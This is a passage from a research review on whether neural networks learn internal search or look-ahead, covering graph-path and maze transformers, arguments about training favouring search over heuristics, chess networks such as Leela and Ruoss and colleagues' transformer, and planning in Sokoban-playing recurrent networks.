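Theoretical work also suggests that training in stages helps. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that explores trees. The agent trains on trees of depth one until its success rate is high enough and then on trees of depth two, after which it can perform depth-first search on deeper trees. Predicting several future tokens at once helps with star graphs, which *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) attributes to the advantage of starting from the end node.

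### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a backward method of this kind in a trained network. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees with 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The network received a tree's connections and a goal leaf, and had to write the path from the root to that leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

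The network works in the following way:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies the parent in each connection to the token for the child. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will make its prediction.
2. In each later layer, the head at the last position finds the connection that leads to the node it has reached and copies that node's parent. This takes it one level up the tree per layer, or five levels in all.
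3. Other positions that hold no useful information, such as commas, serve as working memory. The network starts climbing from other nodes there at the same time, and later joins the resulting pieces of path to the one that starts at the goal.
4. If the goal is still too far away, the network favours children of the current node that aren't leaves.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping parts of the network's internal state between trees. For example, if a head copies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between two trees that have the same node in that place. The swaps preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five steps. Replacing the contents of the working-memory positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps and little effect on paths of five, but it greatly reduced performance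 on longer paths.

The analysis covered only inputs that listed the connections from the leaves upward, although the training data listed them in random order. The network also had separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child, which makes the connections easier to find. A language model reading ordinary text has neither this ordering nor these separate tokens.

The network's main method looks ahead without searching. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so the network never compares alternatives on its way up. It computes where the path must go, then uses that to choose its next step. It considers more than one candidate only when it joins pieces of the path and when it finally favors some children over others.

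The network learned to do this with ordinary next-token prediction, the method that had failed on star graphs. A likely reason is that random trees contain a mixture of depths. Some goals are close to the root, and a long path may include several choices, the last of which can be only a step or two from the goal.

### Training data that favours a shortcut

Training on a mixture of depths can also do harm if some of the problems are too deep. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes to predict which nodes were connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes each. Two layers can cover the nine steps of each chain, so the networks didn't fail for lack of capacity.

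The networks had learned a mixture of two methods, joining paths and the shortcut of counting each node's neighbours. Both methods help early in training. After that, the data determines which one the network comes to rely on. When two nodes are connected by a path too long for the network to trace, only the shortcut gives the right answer, so such graphs strengthen it. Graphs with separate parts weaken it, because it predicts nonexistent connections between the parts.

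Ye and colleagues therefore removed all training graphs with connected nodes more than nine steps apart. The same two-layer network then learned a method that also worked on the chains. The best training data included graphs up to the network's limit but not beyond it, although a small share of deeper graphs did no harm in their simplified transformer. Removing too many graphs was harmful. A one-layer network that could have handled paths of three steps failed to generalise to them when its training graphs contained paths of at most two.

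A network can also avoid search if it always works on the same graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) considers grids in which every connection increases one coordinate. One node can reach another exactly when none of the second node's coordinates is lower. A network that has learned each node's coordinates can therefore tell whether one node can reach another by comparing their coordinates, without following a path. High accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network has learned a search algorithm, a compact description of one graph or a heuristic.

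### Mazes

Mazes resemble graph puzzles but have a spatial layout that a network could learn to represent. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) studies transformer language models trained on text descriptions of mazes up to 7 × 7 squares. The paper identifies features inside the networks that represent connections between particular pairs of squares, and concludes that the networks form an internal model of the maze and use it to choose their route.

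Such a model of the maze doesn't reveal how the network finds a route. The mazes had no loops, so only one route connected any two squares. A network could find it by following many branches at once, by tracing back from the exit as Brinkmann and colleagues' network did, or by eliminating dead ends. To tell these methods apart, researchers would need to see how the network uses its model of the maze from one layer to the next.

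In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model that, at chosen points, feeds its internal vectors back into its input for several steps before it writes the next token. The model learns to predict the tokens that come after. It did substantially better on mazes and Sudoku than a model with standard training. But the extra steps give it more serial computation, so the result isn't evidence of what it can do in one forward pass.

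### From toy graphs to language models

These experiments show that gradient descent can find a genuine search algorithm that fits into one forward pass, at least in a small transformer with suitable training data. The failures are harder to generalise from, because several became successes after small changes to the data. Frydenlund cautions against using graph search to represent search in general, since some of the difficulty may come from the experimental settings.

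Language models train on text, which differs from these puzzles in ways that could help or hinder search. Like the balanced puzzles, text mixes easy and hard problems. Its words also have meanings, so a model may be able to guess which facts belong together before it traces any connections, whereas nodes 9 and 4 in a puzzle are related only by the connection between them. But text is also full of the kind of regularities that led Ye and colleagues' networks to learn a shortcut, and nobody designs a language model's training data to make heuristics useless or to keep every problem within the network's capacity.

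Xu and colleagues see the artificiality of star graphs as an advantage, because the graphs contain no clues that could replace planning. Their results are the most relevant to current systems, since they tested large language models as well as small networks. The results suggest that pretraining on text gives a model some ability to trace several steps internally, and that larger models mostly handle more arms, with only a few extra steps of depth. But GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. A model limited to seven steps on meaningless numbers may also be able to look further ahead in a familiar domain, where it can recognise common sequences and skip the steps in between.

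*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of planning in language models as they wrote out their reasoning, by using a model's internal vectors to predict its upcoming tokens. The correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two steps, but accuracy fell beyond that, especially on questions that depended on factual knowledge or the meaning of words. Longer-range predictions worked only for tasks such as parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even), where the written solutions follow a regular pattern. The model could predict later tokens in those solutions from the pattern, without comparing alternatives.

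## Does training favour stored knowledge over search?

In the graph experiments, small transformers learned to search when the training puzzles offered no useful heuristic, and often learned a shortcut when one was available. Most tasks fall between these extremes. Researchers have argued about whether training generally favours stored knowledge or search, and the largest measurements of how well a network can perform using stored knowledge come from chess.

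### A short program or a quick one

Hubinger and colleagues gave the main argument for expecting training to produce search. Performing a complicated task well takes a complicated policy, but training has a bias toward simple solutions. A simple search program can generate a complicated policy without spelling it out. In their example of a long maze, a general path-finding program is shorter than a list of every turn on the way out. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a program that solves any maze, even if the model is trained on only one.

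Their second argument concerns variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, that the task comes in N forms, and that each form needs its own policy. If training spends everything on tuning those policies, each form gets P/N bits. Training could instead spend f bits on building a search procedure that supplies x bits every time it runs. Each form then gets

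(P − f)/N + x bits.

The search option is better when N, the number of forms, is greater than f/x. If P is 10,000, f is 5,000 and x is 10, the threshold is 500 forms. With 100 forms, tuning gives each form 100 bits and the search option gives each 60. With 1,000 forms, tuning gives each 10 bits and the search option gives each 15.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that every form needs a completely separate policy. In chess, a rule against leaving the queen where a pawn can take it applies in a huge number of positions, so a network has to learn it only once. N is then the number of situations that need different knowledge, which may be far smaller than the number of positions. They also noted that the computation available to a network when it runs limits x.

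The main reply to the compression argument is that description length ignores running time, which is limited in a network. A program that finishes in a millisecond counts the same as an equally long one that takes a century. Gradient descent, however, chooses among settings of Leela's 109 million parameters that all take up the same space and run in about the same number of operations. A network therefore gains nothing directly from containing a short program, and it cannot run any program that needs more operations than it has. Even a search that fits uses operations and memory that could have gone to more heuristics, so training should keep the search only if it reduces the error more than those heuristics would.

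Hubinger and colleagues accepted part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out during training, and conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem never contains an optimiser. They also pointed out that gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so a search procedure that helps only once most of its parts are in place may never form. This seems to have happened on the star graphs.

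They thought that training would usually favour heuristics over search in networks that take far more computation to train than to run. But they saw chess, Go and shogi as exceptions, because the best programs for these games relied on a handwritten tree search. They thought it plausible that a network trained to play chess well without one would have to learn something like a tree search internally.

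### Search that lists few candidates

The reply works best against programs that list and score many candidates. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that efficient search does little of this. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Shops are everywhere but free time is scarce, so the person checks the calendar first, then picks a shop near wherever they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, which moves the trip to the end of the day. The person has ruled out most possible plans without listing and scoring complete ones.

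Checking the calendar first is a heuristic, and Wentworth described problem relaxation as a general way to produce such heuristics. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. If a maze had no walls, the shortest way out would be a straight line, and A* can use the length of that line to decide where to look next. Many of these heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person should check the calendar first whether they are planning a workout or a meeting. A network could therefore learn one set of heuristics and one procedure for applying them, and use both for many goals.

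Wentworth also pointed out that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may contain a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a program that accepts any start and destination can call itself to find the shorter routes. He thought this made a general procedure more compact than a collection of specialised ones. He expected training to favour compact solutions because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary. More parameter settings then implement that policy, so training is more likely to find one.

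Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search, partly conceded in the comments on Wentworth's post. He considered problem relaxation a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it takes. But he thought recursion favoured search only in recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly. He also still rejected the argument from compactness, because he thought training with weight decay, which keeps the parameters close to zero, selects for small parameters rather than short programs. If most of GPT-3's parameters were free to vary, he reasoned, people should have been able to shrink such models by a factor of 10 to 100, but he saw a factor of only about two before performance dropped sharply.

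Lucius Bushnaq replied that if even half of the possible directions of change were free, the target would already be very large. A free direction may also combine many parameters, in which case nobody can simply delete a single parameter. His early calculations suggested that networks with fewer independent features occupy larger regions of the parameter space, which would make small parameters and simple programs occur together more often. Vendrov agreed that his own view depended on this question, which the exchange left open.

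For a transformer, Wentworth's argument works better against the objection about listing candidates than against the one about serial steps. The grocery plan involves few options, but the person has to choose a time before choosing a shop. Leela's 15 layers might have room for several such steps. A recursive procedure would soon run out of layers, and would need a new copy of itself at each level of recursion. The argument therefore makes shallow, selective search more plausible, but adds little support for deep search.

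Wentworth also defined search more broadly, as any process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that this seems to include fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix, which doesn't involve comparing options. A network could therefore fit Wentworth's definition without comparing any candidate solutions.

Both sides can accept the results on graph puzzles, because heuristics help little there and no alternative to search takes less computation. Chess is a harder case because both calculation and general knowledge improve play.

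### Chess from learned evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a transformer can learn the move scores that a chess engine finds by search. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in roughly 530 million positions from Lichess games. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the scores. The network takes a position and one legal move, and returns a probability for each of 128 ranges of the player's chance of winning.

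The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Only the difference between two Elo ratings is meaningful. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 points above about 91%. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where solving a puzzle meant finding every move of the solution.

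The gap of almost 600 points between the ratings has several possible causes. People often resign in lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. Programs also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. People on Lichess seldom play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Ruoss and colleagues described the rating against people as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids that label because the evidence comes almost entirely from online blitz, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

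The network could not have played this well by memorising positions, since its training data lacked most of the positions in later games and contained only 1.33% of those in the puzzles. It also had too few parameters to store the labels. Each label is one of 128 ranges and takes seven bits, so 15.3 billion labels take up about 13 gigabytes uncompressed, roughly 25 times as much as 270 million parameters at 16 bits each.

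In another experiment that supports this, training on a wider variety of positions helped a small network far more than repetition. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions from the training data. When they instead included positions as often as they came up in real games, the network got more practice on common openings, but its puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

These results rule out a table of positions, but they don't show what the network learned instead. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that they had distilled an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm into a transformer. However, they measured how well the network approximated the algorithm's results, which a network can do without using the same steps. Heuristics also generalise to new positions, as the patterns in Deep Blue's evaluation function did.

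They also varied the number of layers, since a network that searches step by step might search further with more layers. With the number of parameters fixed, a small network solved 79.5% of 1,000 puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The gains levelled off at about 16 layers, which is weak evidence against a long search that advances with each layer.

Other explanations are possible. A deeper network with the same number of parameters has to be narrower, so the 32-layer version had less memory at each position. The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The network with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2, and networks with 8 layers and apparently identical settings scored between 79.5% and 84% in different parts of the study. The two largest models were equally wide, and doubling the layers from 8 to 16, which also doubled the parameters,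 added about 40 points to the tournament rating.

### What search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without tree search, which makes it possible to measure what search adds to a network. The ratings below come from that tournament.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network, one pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
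| AlphaZero | Value network on every legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | MCTS with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network, one pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value network on every legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | MCTS with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' 270M transformer | Network on every legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms for every legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

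With 400 simulations, Leela gained 566 Elo over its policy network alone, and AlphaZero gained 693. At those differences, Leela with search should score about 96% of the available game points against its own network without search, and AlphaZero about 98%. From one evaluation to 400, the gain averages about 65 Elo per doubling for Leela and 80 for AlphaZero.

The rows in which a network scores every legal move already include some search. An ordinary program lists the moves, runs the network on each and picks the move with the best score. This is a one-ply search with the network as its evaluation function, and it takes 20 to 30 forward passes in a typical position. It accounts for 126 points of Leela's gain and 215 of AlphaZero's. The 270M transformer chooses its moves in the same way, so its rating of 2895 against people doesn't show what a transformer can do in one forward pass.

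Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks to name Stockfish's best move in a single pass. With 40 million training examples each, these networks were about 250 points weaker than those that scored the moves one by one. The difference may be due to the labels rather than the lack of search. A best move contains less information than a full set of scores, and Ruoss and colleagues suspected that training on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves would remove most of the difference.

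Leela's developers train on richer labels like these, and their results support the suspicion. Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer of similar size to predict how an earlier Leela network with MCTS had divided its visits among the possible moves. With one pass per move played, their transformer was rated 2347, about 50 points above the 270M transformer. Scoring each legal move separately added only 38 points.

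In 2026, Monroe and colleagues reported a rating of 2374 for a newer Leela transformer using a single pass, and 2466 when it scored every legal move. The single pass took 7.6 billion operations per move, against 427 billion for all the passes of the 270M transformer. A transformer can therefore play at this level without an outer loop over legal moves.

A single pass is still much weaker than a full search. Both Leela papers anchored their ratings to the 270M transformer's rating of 2299, so their results are roughly comparable with those in the table. The newer network's single pass is rated almost 500 points below the older Leela with 400 simulations. Single-pass strength rose by only 27 points between the 2024 and 2026 papers, which is within the margin of error.

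Search can also be fast in practice. On the hardware that Ruoss and colleagues used, Leela needed 116 milliseconds for 400 simulations, about twice as long as the 270M transformer needed to score the legal moves in a position, and was 559 points stronger. The comparison favours Leela because its developers optimise it for speed, but it shows why competitive engines still search.

Better stored knowledge makes search stronger too. When Monroe and colleagues replaced Leela's older convolutional network with the new transformer and kept the tree search, the engine gained more than 100 points.

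### Where each method fails

According to strong chess players recruited by Ruoss and colleagues, a single tactical blunder could usually explain the 270M transformer's losses to other programs. In one game, the network took a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop three plies later. In another, it gave up a rook for a knight and rated its position as better, contrary to Stockfish's evaluation. On the next move, its rating matched Stockfish's. A shallow search is good at catching mistakes like the first, because it reaches the position where the piece has been lost.

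The networks also had trouble finishing games they were winning. In one position, the smallest network could force checkmate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another, and it played the slower one. It has no record of its earlier plans, so on its next turn it might start a different winning plan, and then switch again. Enough switches can turn a win into a draw, or a loss if the network makes a mistake.

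Part of the problem was that Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network never learned that a mate in three is quicker than a mate in five. They worked around this with search, playing Stockfish's choice whenever both the network and Stockfish gave the network's top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network received only the current position, so they also added a separate rule that lowered the score of any move that would complete the repetition.

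Stored knowledge can also fail when the starting conditions change. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The smallest network was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz but only 1539 in Chess960. Ratings in two variants aren't strictly comparable, but the 515-point drop suggests that much of what the network knew was specific to normal openings. A search program needs few changes to play Chess960, because the rules for moving pieces are almost the same.

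Search can fail to recognise a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break down. However far a program looks ahead, it still has extra material and finds no sign that it cannot win. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela reached a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated its position as clearly winning, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers' transformer, in one pass, gave a probability of 93% to the only move that held the draw and put the chance of a draw at 76%. The example shows that one learned pattern can replace a search of any practical depth, but Monroe and Chalmers chose it to illustrate their network's strengths, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

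A stronger player is also not always better at tactics. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, the newer Leela transformer trained further by playing against itself without tree search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 rating points.

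The original network had already come close to solving the puzzles that it solved after the extra training. In 71% of the original network's failures, the correct move was its second choice. The extra training raised some of these moves to first choice, but it recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. This looks more like a better ranking of the network's existing top candidates than a new ability to search deeper. However, the training was brief and was designed to keep the network close to its original move probabilities.

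### Trading training for search

If stored knowledge and search can replace each other, it should be possible to measure how much of one makes up for a given amount of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size. Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and had these versions play each other.

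All the networks were trained with a tree search of 64 positions per move. To measure how much training could replace search during play, Jones took the networks trained on the 9 × 9 board and varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions. Training with ten times as much computation made up for using about one-fifteenth as much during play. This held down to a search of a single position, which means using the network alone. At this rate, replacing a search of 512 positions with the network alone takes about 200 times as much computation in training.

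The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation to help more during play than during training. A search during play only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might meet. But every later game benefits from the training. If the rate holds, a program reaches a given strength with the least total computation when its training uses about 1.2 times as much as all the moves it will ever play.

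A transformer limited to one forward pass does a fixed amount of computation per move, so it can improve only through further training or a larger network. Jones's rate shows that this can work, at least for small networks on a small board where perfect play is within reach. Nobody has shown that the same rate applies to chess, where single-pass networks are still hundreds of rating points behind the engines that search.

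The exchange also moves much of the search into training. Jones's networks learned from games in which every move came from a tree search, and the 270M chess transformer learned from 24 years' worth of Stockfish's calculations. Monroe and Chalmers' training data contained about 100 billion positions from games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. Their transformer learned to predict in a single pass the results of those searches, which took about 60 trillion evaluations in total.

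## Do game-playing networks look ahead internally?

A network that plays chess well in one forward pass might rely on a large collection of patterns, a procedure for working out future moves, or both. You can't tell which from its rating, so researchers have looked inside such networks for signs that they represent future moves and use them to choose the current one. Chess suits this work because programmers have written chess search algorithms by hand for decades and know what they look like.

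### Signs of a planned follow-up

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without the tree search that the full engine runs. To find positions where simple patterns would probably not be enough, they filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, or if the network they were studying gave any of them less than 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which kept lines that were close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

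This selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that the solver just moved, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. One example is the knight sacrifice on g6, which prepares for the rook to give mate on h4. The experiments tested whether information about the later rook move affects the choice of the knight move.

The first method was activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one input to another. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position, for instance with an extra pawn, in which the solution no longer worked. They picked alterations that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weak network, so the difference was subtle. They then ran Leela on the original position and, after a chosen layer, replaced one square's vector with the same square's vector from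 the altered position. If Leela then gave the solution a lower probability, the original vector had held information that the network needed.

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the destination of the follow-up move became important. In the last layers, the destination of the first move mattered most, and Leela uses that square to compute the move's score. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the solution. Patching the follow-up move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle other than these three lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

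The second method was ablation, which sets part of a network to zero. One of Leela's 360 attention heads, head 12 in layer 12, often carries information from the destination of the follow-up move to the destination of the first move (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for those two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

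Jenner and colleagues also ablated the heads that focus on squares a particular piece could reach. When the follow-up was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's new square. This kind of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, all with lines longer than three plies. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is what we would expect if the network uses its rook heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack.

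Researchers also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the destination of the first move, the probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, while patching and ablation test whether the network uses it.

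Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead, since information about a future move affects the present one. They don't show that Leela searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the correct line and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply went to a different square. In those puzzles, the connection from the follow-up square to the first mattered less than the rest of head 12 combined.

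### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz applied the same methods to later moves in the line and found weaker signs of look-ahead for more distant moves. At the seventh ply, patching had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than on a network with random weights.

Leela's behaviour also depended on which moves shared a destination. Head 12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the solver's next move went elsewhere. It responded to this pattern at plies 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and more weakly at plies 5 to 7. It was more active in lines that ended in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer was more active in other lines. The network therefore seems to have a few mechanisms for common kinds of tactics, each working at several depths.

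Cruz tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, using puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and each move led to a nearly forced line through different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the follow-up square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Where both lines had the capture pattern, head 12 carried information back separately in each line.

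This is the most direct evidence that candidate lines compete inside Leela. The samples are small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four groups that Cruz analysed. In at least half the puzzles, Leela also noticeably favoured one of the two moves, which may have reduced the measured effects.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different method to compare rival moves in BT4, a newer Leela network with 15 layers and a width of 1,024. They approximated each attention and feed-forward block with 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active at any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". For each of the network's two leading moves, they found the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability.

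The two sets shared 7% of their combined features on average, compared with the 0.17% expected for randomly chosen features. The overlap was under 2% when the network had a clear favourite and about 14% when both moves started from the same square. Features also strongly affected others for the same move but had little effect on those for different moves.

BT4 therefore seems to process its leading moves in parallel and mostly separately. Part of this separation follows from its design, because the output stage computes a move's score from only two squares. The features are approximate, and in some layers they leave more than a third of the variation in a block's output unexplained. Even so, the method independently supported the earlier findings. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6, Lin and colleagues found features for a rook attack on h4, and a later feature that passed this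 information to g6.

### Solutions that don't reach the output

A network could look ahead without the result deciding its move. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to Leela to read its provisional move after every layer. In many puzzles, the solution was the top move in some middle layer but not in the output, and they called these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

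The signs of look-ahead were almost the same in both groups. A probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Cutting head 12's connection between the two squares again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

Something else in the network outweighed this information. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that gives no check and captures nothing. In 63%, the solution was still the top choice after the last layer's attention heads had run, so only the final feed-forward block displaced it.

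Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. Most positions in its training games don't call for a sacrifice, so caution would usually be right. To test this, they used an old Stockfish evaluation function to measure how much Leela's moves reduced the opponent's threats. They then found which change to the activations would make Leela reduce threats more, and pushed the activations of the second-to-last layer in the opposite direction. This technique, called steering, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

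On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved 34% of the puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer, so the change did more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Making Leela less cautious favours checks and sacrifices in general, and these are often the solutions to puzzles. This may also explain some of the 71.7%.

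Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles came from its training labels. They ran the tree search that produces those labels on the same puzzles, and it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the solution. The network's answers were therefore errors by the standard of its training.

### Calculation or long patterns

The main objection to these findings is that a network could be recognising patterns that span several moves instead of looking ahead. The pattern for the knight sacrifice might include a pawn that has to capture on g6, a rook that can reach h4, and a king with no escape. A network that had learned this pattern would need information from h4 to choose the knight move, even if it never worked out the consequences of any move. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

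In 2024, a critic of the look-ahead interpretation tried to distinguish the two using Leela's value output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. If Leela chooses a move because it has found a forced mate, it should also predict a win with high confidence. The critic used composed problems, which don't resemble positions from ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

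Leela's policy output gave the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. But its value output gave White an average winning chance of only about 40% in the problems Leela solved and 30% in those it didn't, regardless of the length of the mate. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to around zero, although White was winning in every problem. Leela was also more likely to find the first move of a long mate than of a short one, the opposite of what a search would produce.

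Erik Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that it had picked natural-looking first moves without calculating why they worked. His team had used the weak network to filter out such cases. But he thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store patterns.

They disagreed more about the concepts. The critic argued that a real algorithm should work in unfamiliar positions and make much of the stored knowledge unnecessary, so at some point in training a network should switch from relying on that knowledge to using the algorithm. Jenner saw no such turning point. He placed Leela on a range from a pure lookup table to a brute-force tree search, far from both ends. The critic suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems where both sides cooperate to reach checkmate.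 A look-ahead algorithm should adapt to these quickly, while patterns from normal play should help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of its patterns, so this experiment might not settle the question.

The composed problems are good evidence that Leela doesn't reliably calculate long mates. They are weaker evidence about whether it looks three plies ahead in the kind of position it trained on, which is where the evidence for look-ahead is strongest.

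A more technical objection is that probing and patching can give misleading results. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) looks for an internal representation of pins in the 270M-parameter chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained. A pinned piece can't legally move because moving would expose its own king. A probe detected pins well, and patching the activations along the corresponding direction changed the network's predicted chance of winning. These two results would normally suggest that the network uses the concept.

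Two checks made this less convincing. First, a patch along a direction for a broader concept, a king standing in line with a rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect than a patch of the same size along the original direction, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. Second, patching rarely changed the move the network recommended, although it changed the network's predictions much more often.

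The first problem affects Jenner and colleagues less because they made specific comparisons: one square with the others, one attention weight with the other 4,095, and rook heads with bishop heads. But they measured changes in probability, and even a large change needn't alter which move ranks first. Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the solution still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. When they cut head 12's connection, the solution no longer ranked first in 30% of these puzzles. The connection therefore sometimes decides which move ranks first, but other information is usually enough to keep the solution there.

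### Networks that plan in Sokoban

The clearest case of learned planning comes from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters by rewarding it for solving levels, without giving it a search algorithm or a model of the game. For each move, the network runs through its three layers three times with the same weights, which gives it nine layers in sequence. It carries its internal state over to the next move, so it can keep working on its plan during a few moves that make no progress, whereas Leela starts again at every position.

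The network solved 4.7% more levels when the researchers made it wait six steps before its first move. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. It also made the network less likely to push a box onto a nearby target when this would spoil the rest of the level.

The network was never told to wait, but it sometimes walked in circles, mostly in the first few steps of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. To find out why, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each circle with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60% of cases, the network then made the same moves it had originally made after circling, for at least the next 30 steps, which suggests that circling had given it time to compute.

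Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, observed plans forming in a similar network. They trained a probe to predict, for every square, whether a box would leave it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers gave the network extra time.

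The researchers also changed the network's plans by adding the probes' directions to its activations. In levels designed for this test, they marked a short route as unused and pointed the first step toward a longer one. Depending on the layer, the network took the longer route in 90% to 99% of levels when the route was for the player, and in 56% to 81% when it was for a box. Random directions of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of levels.

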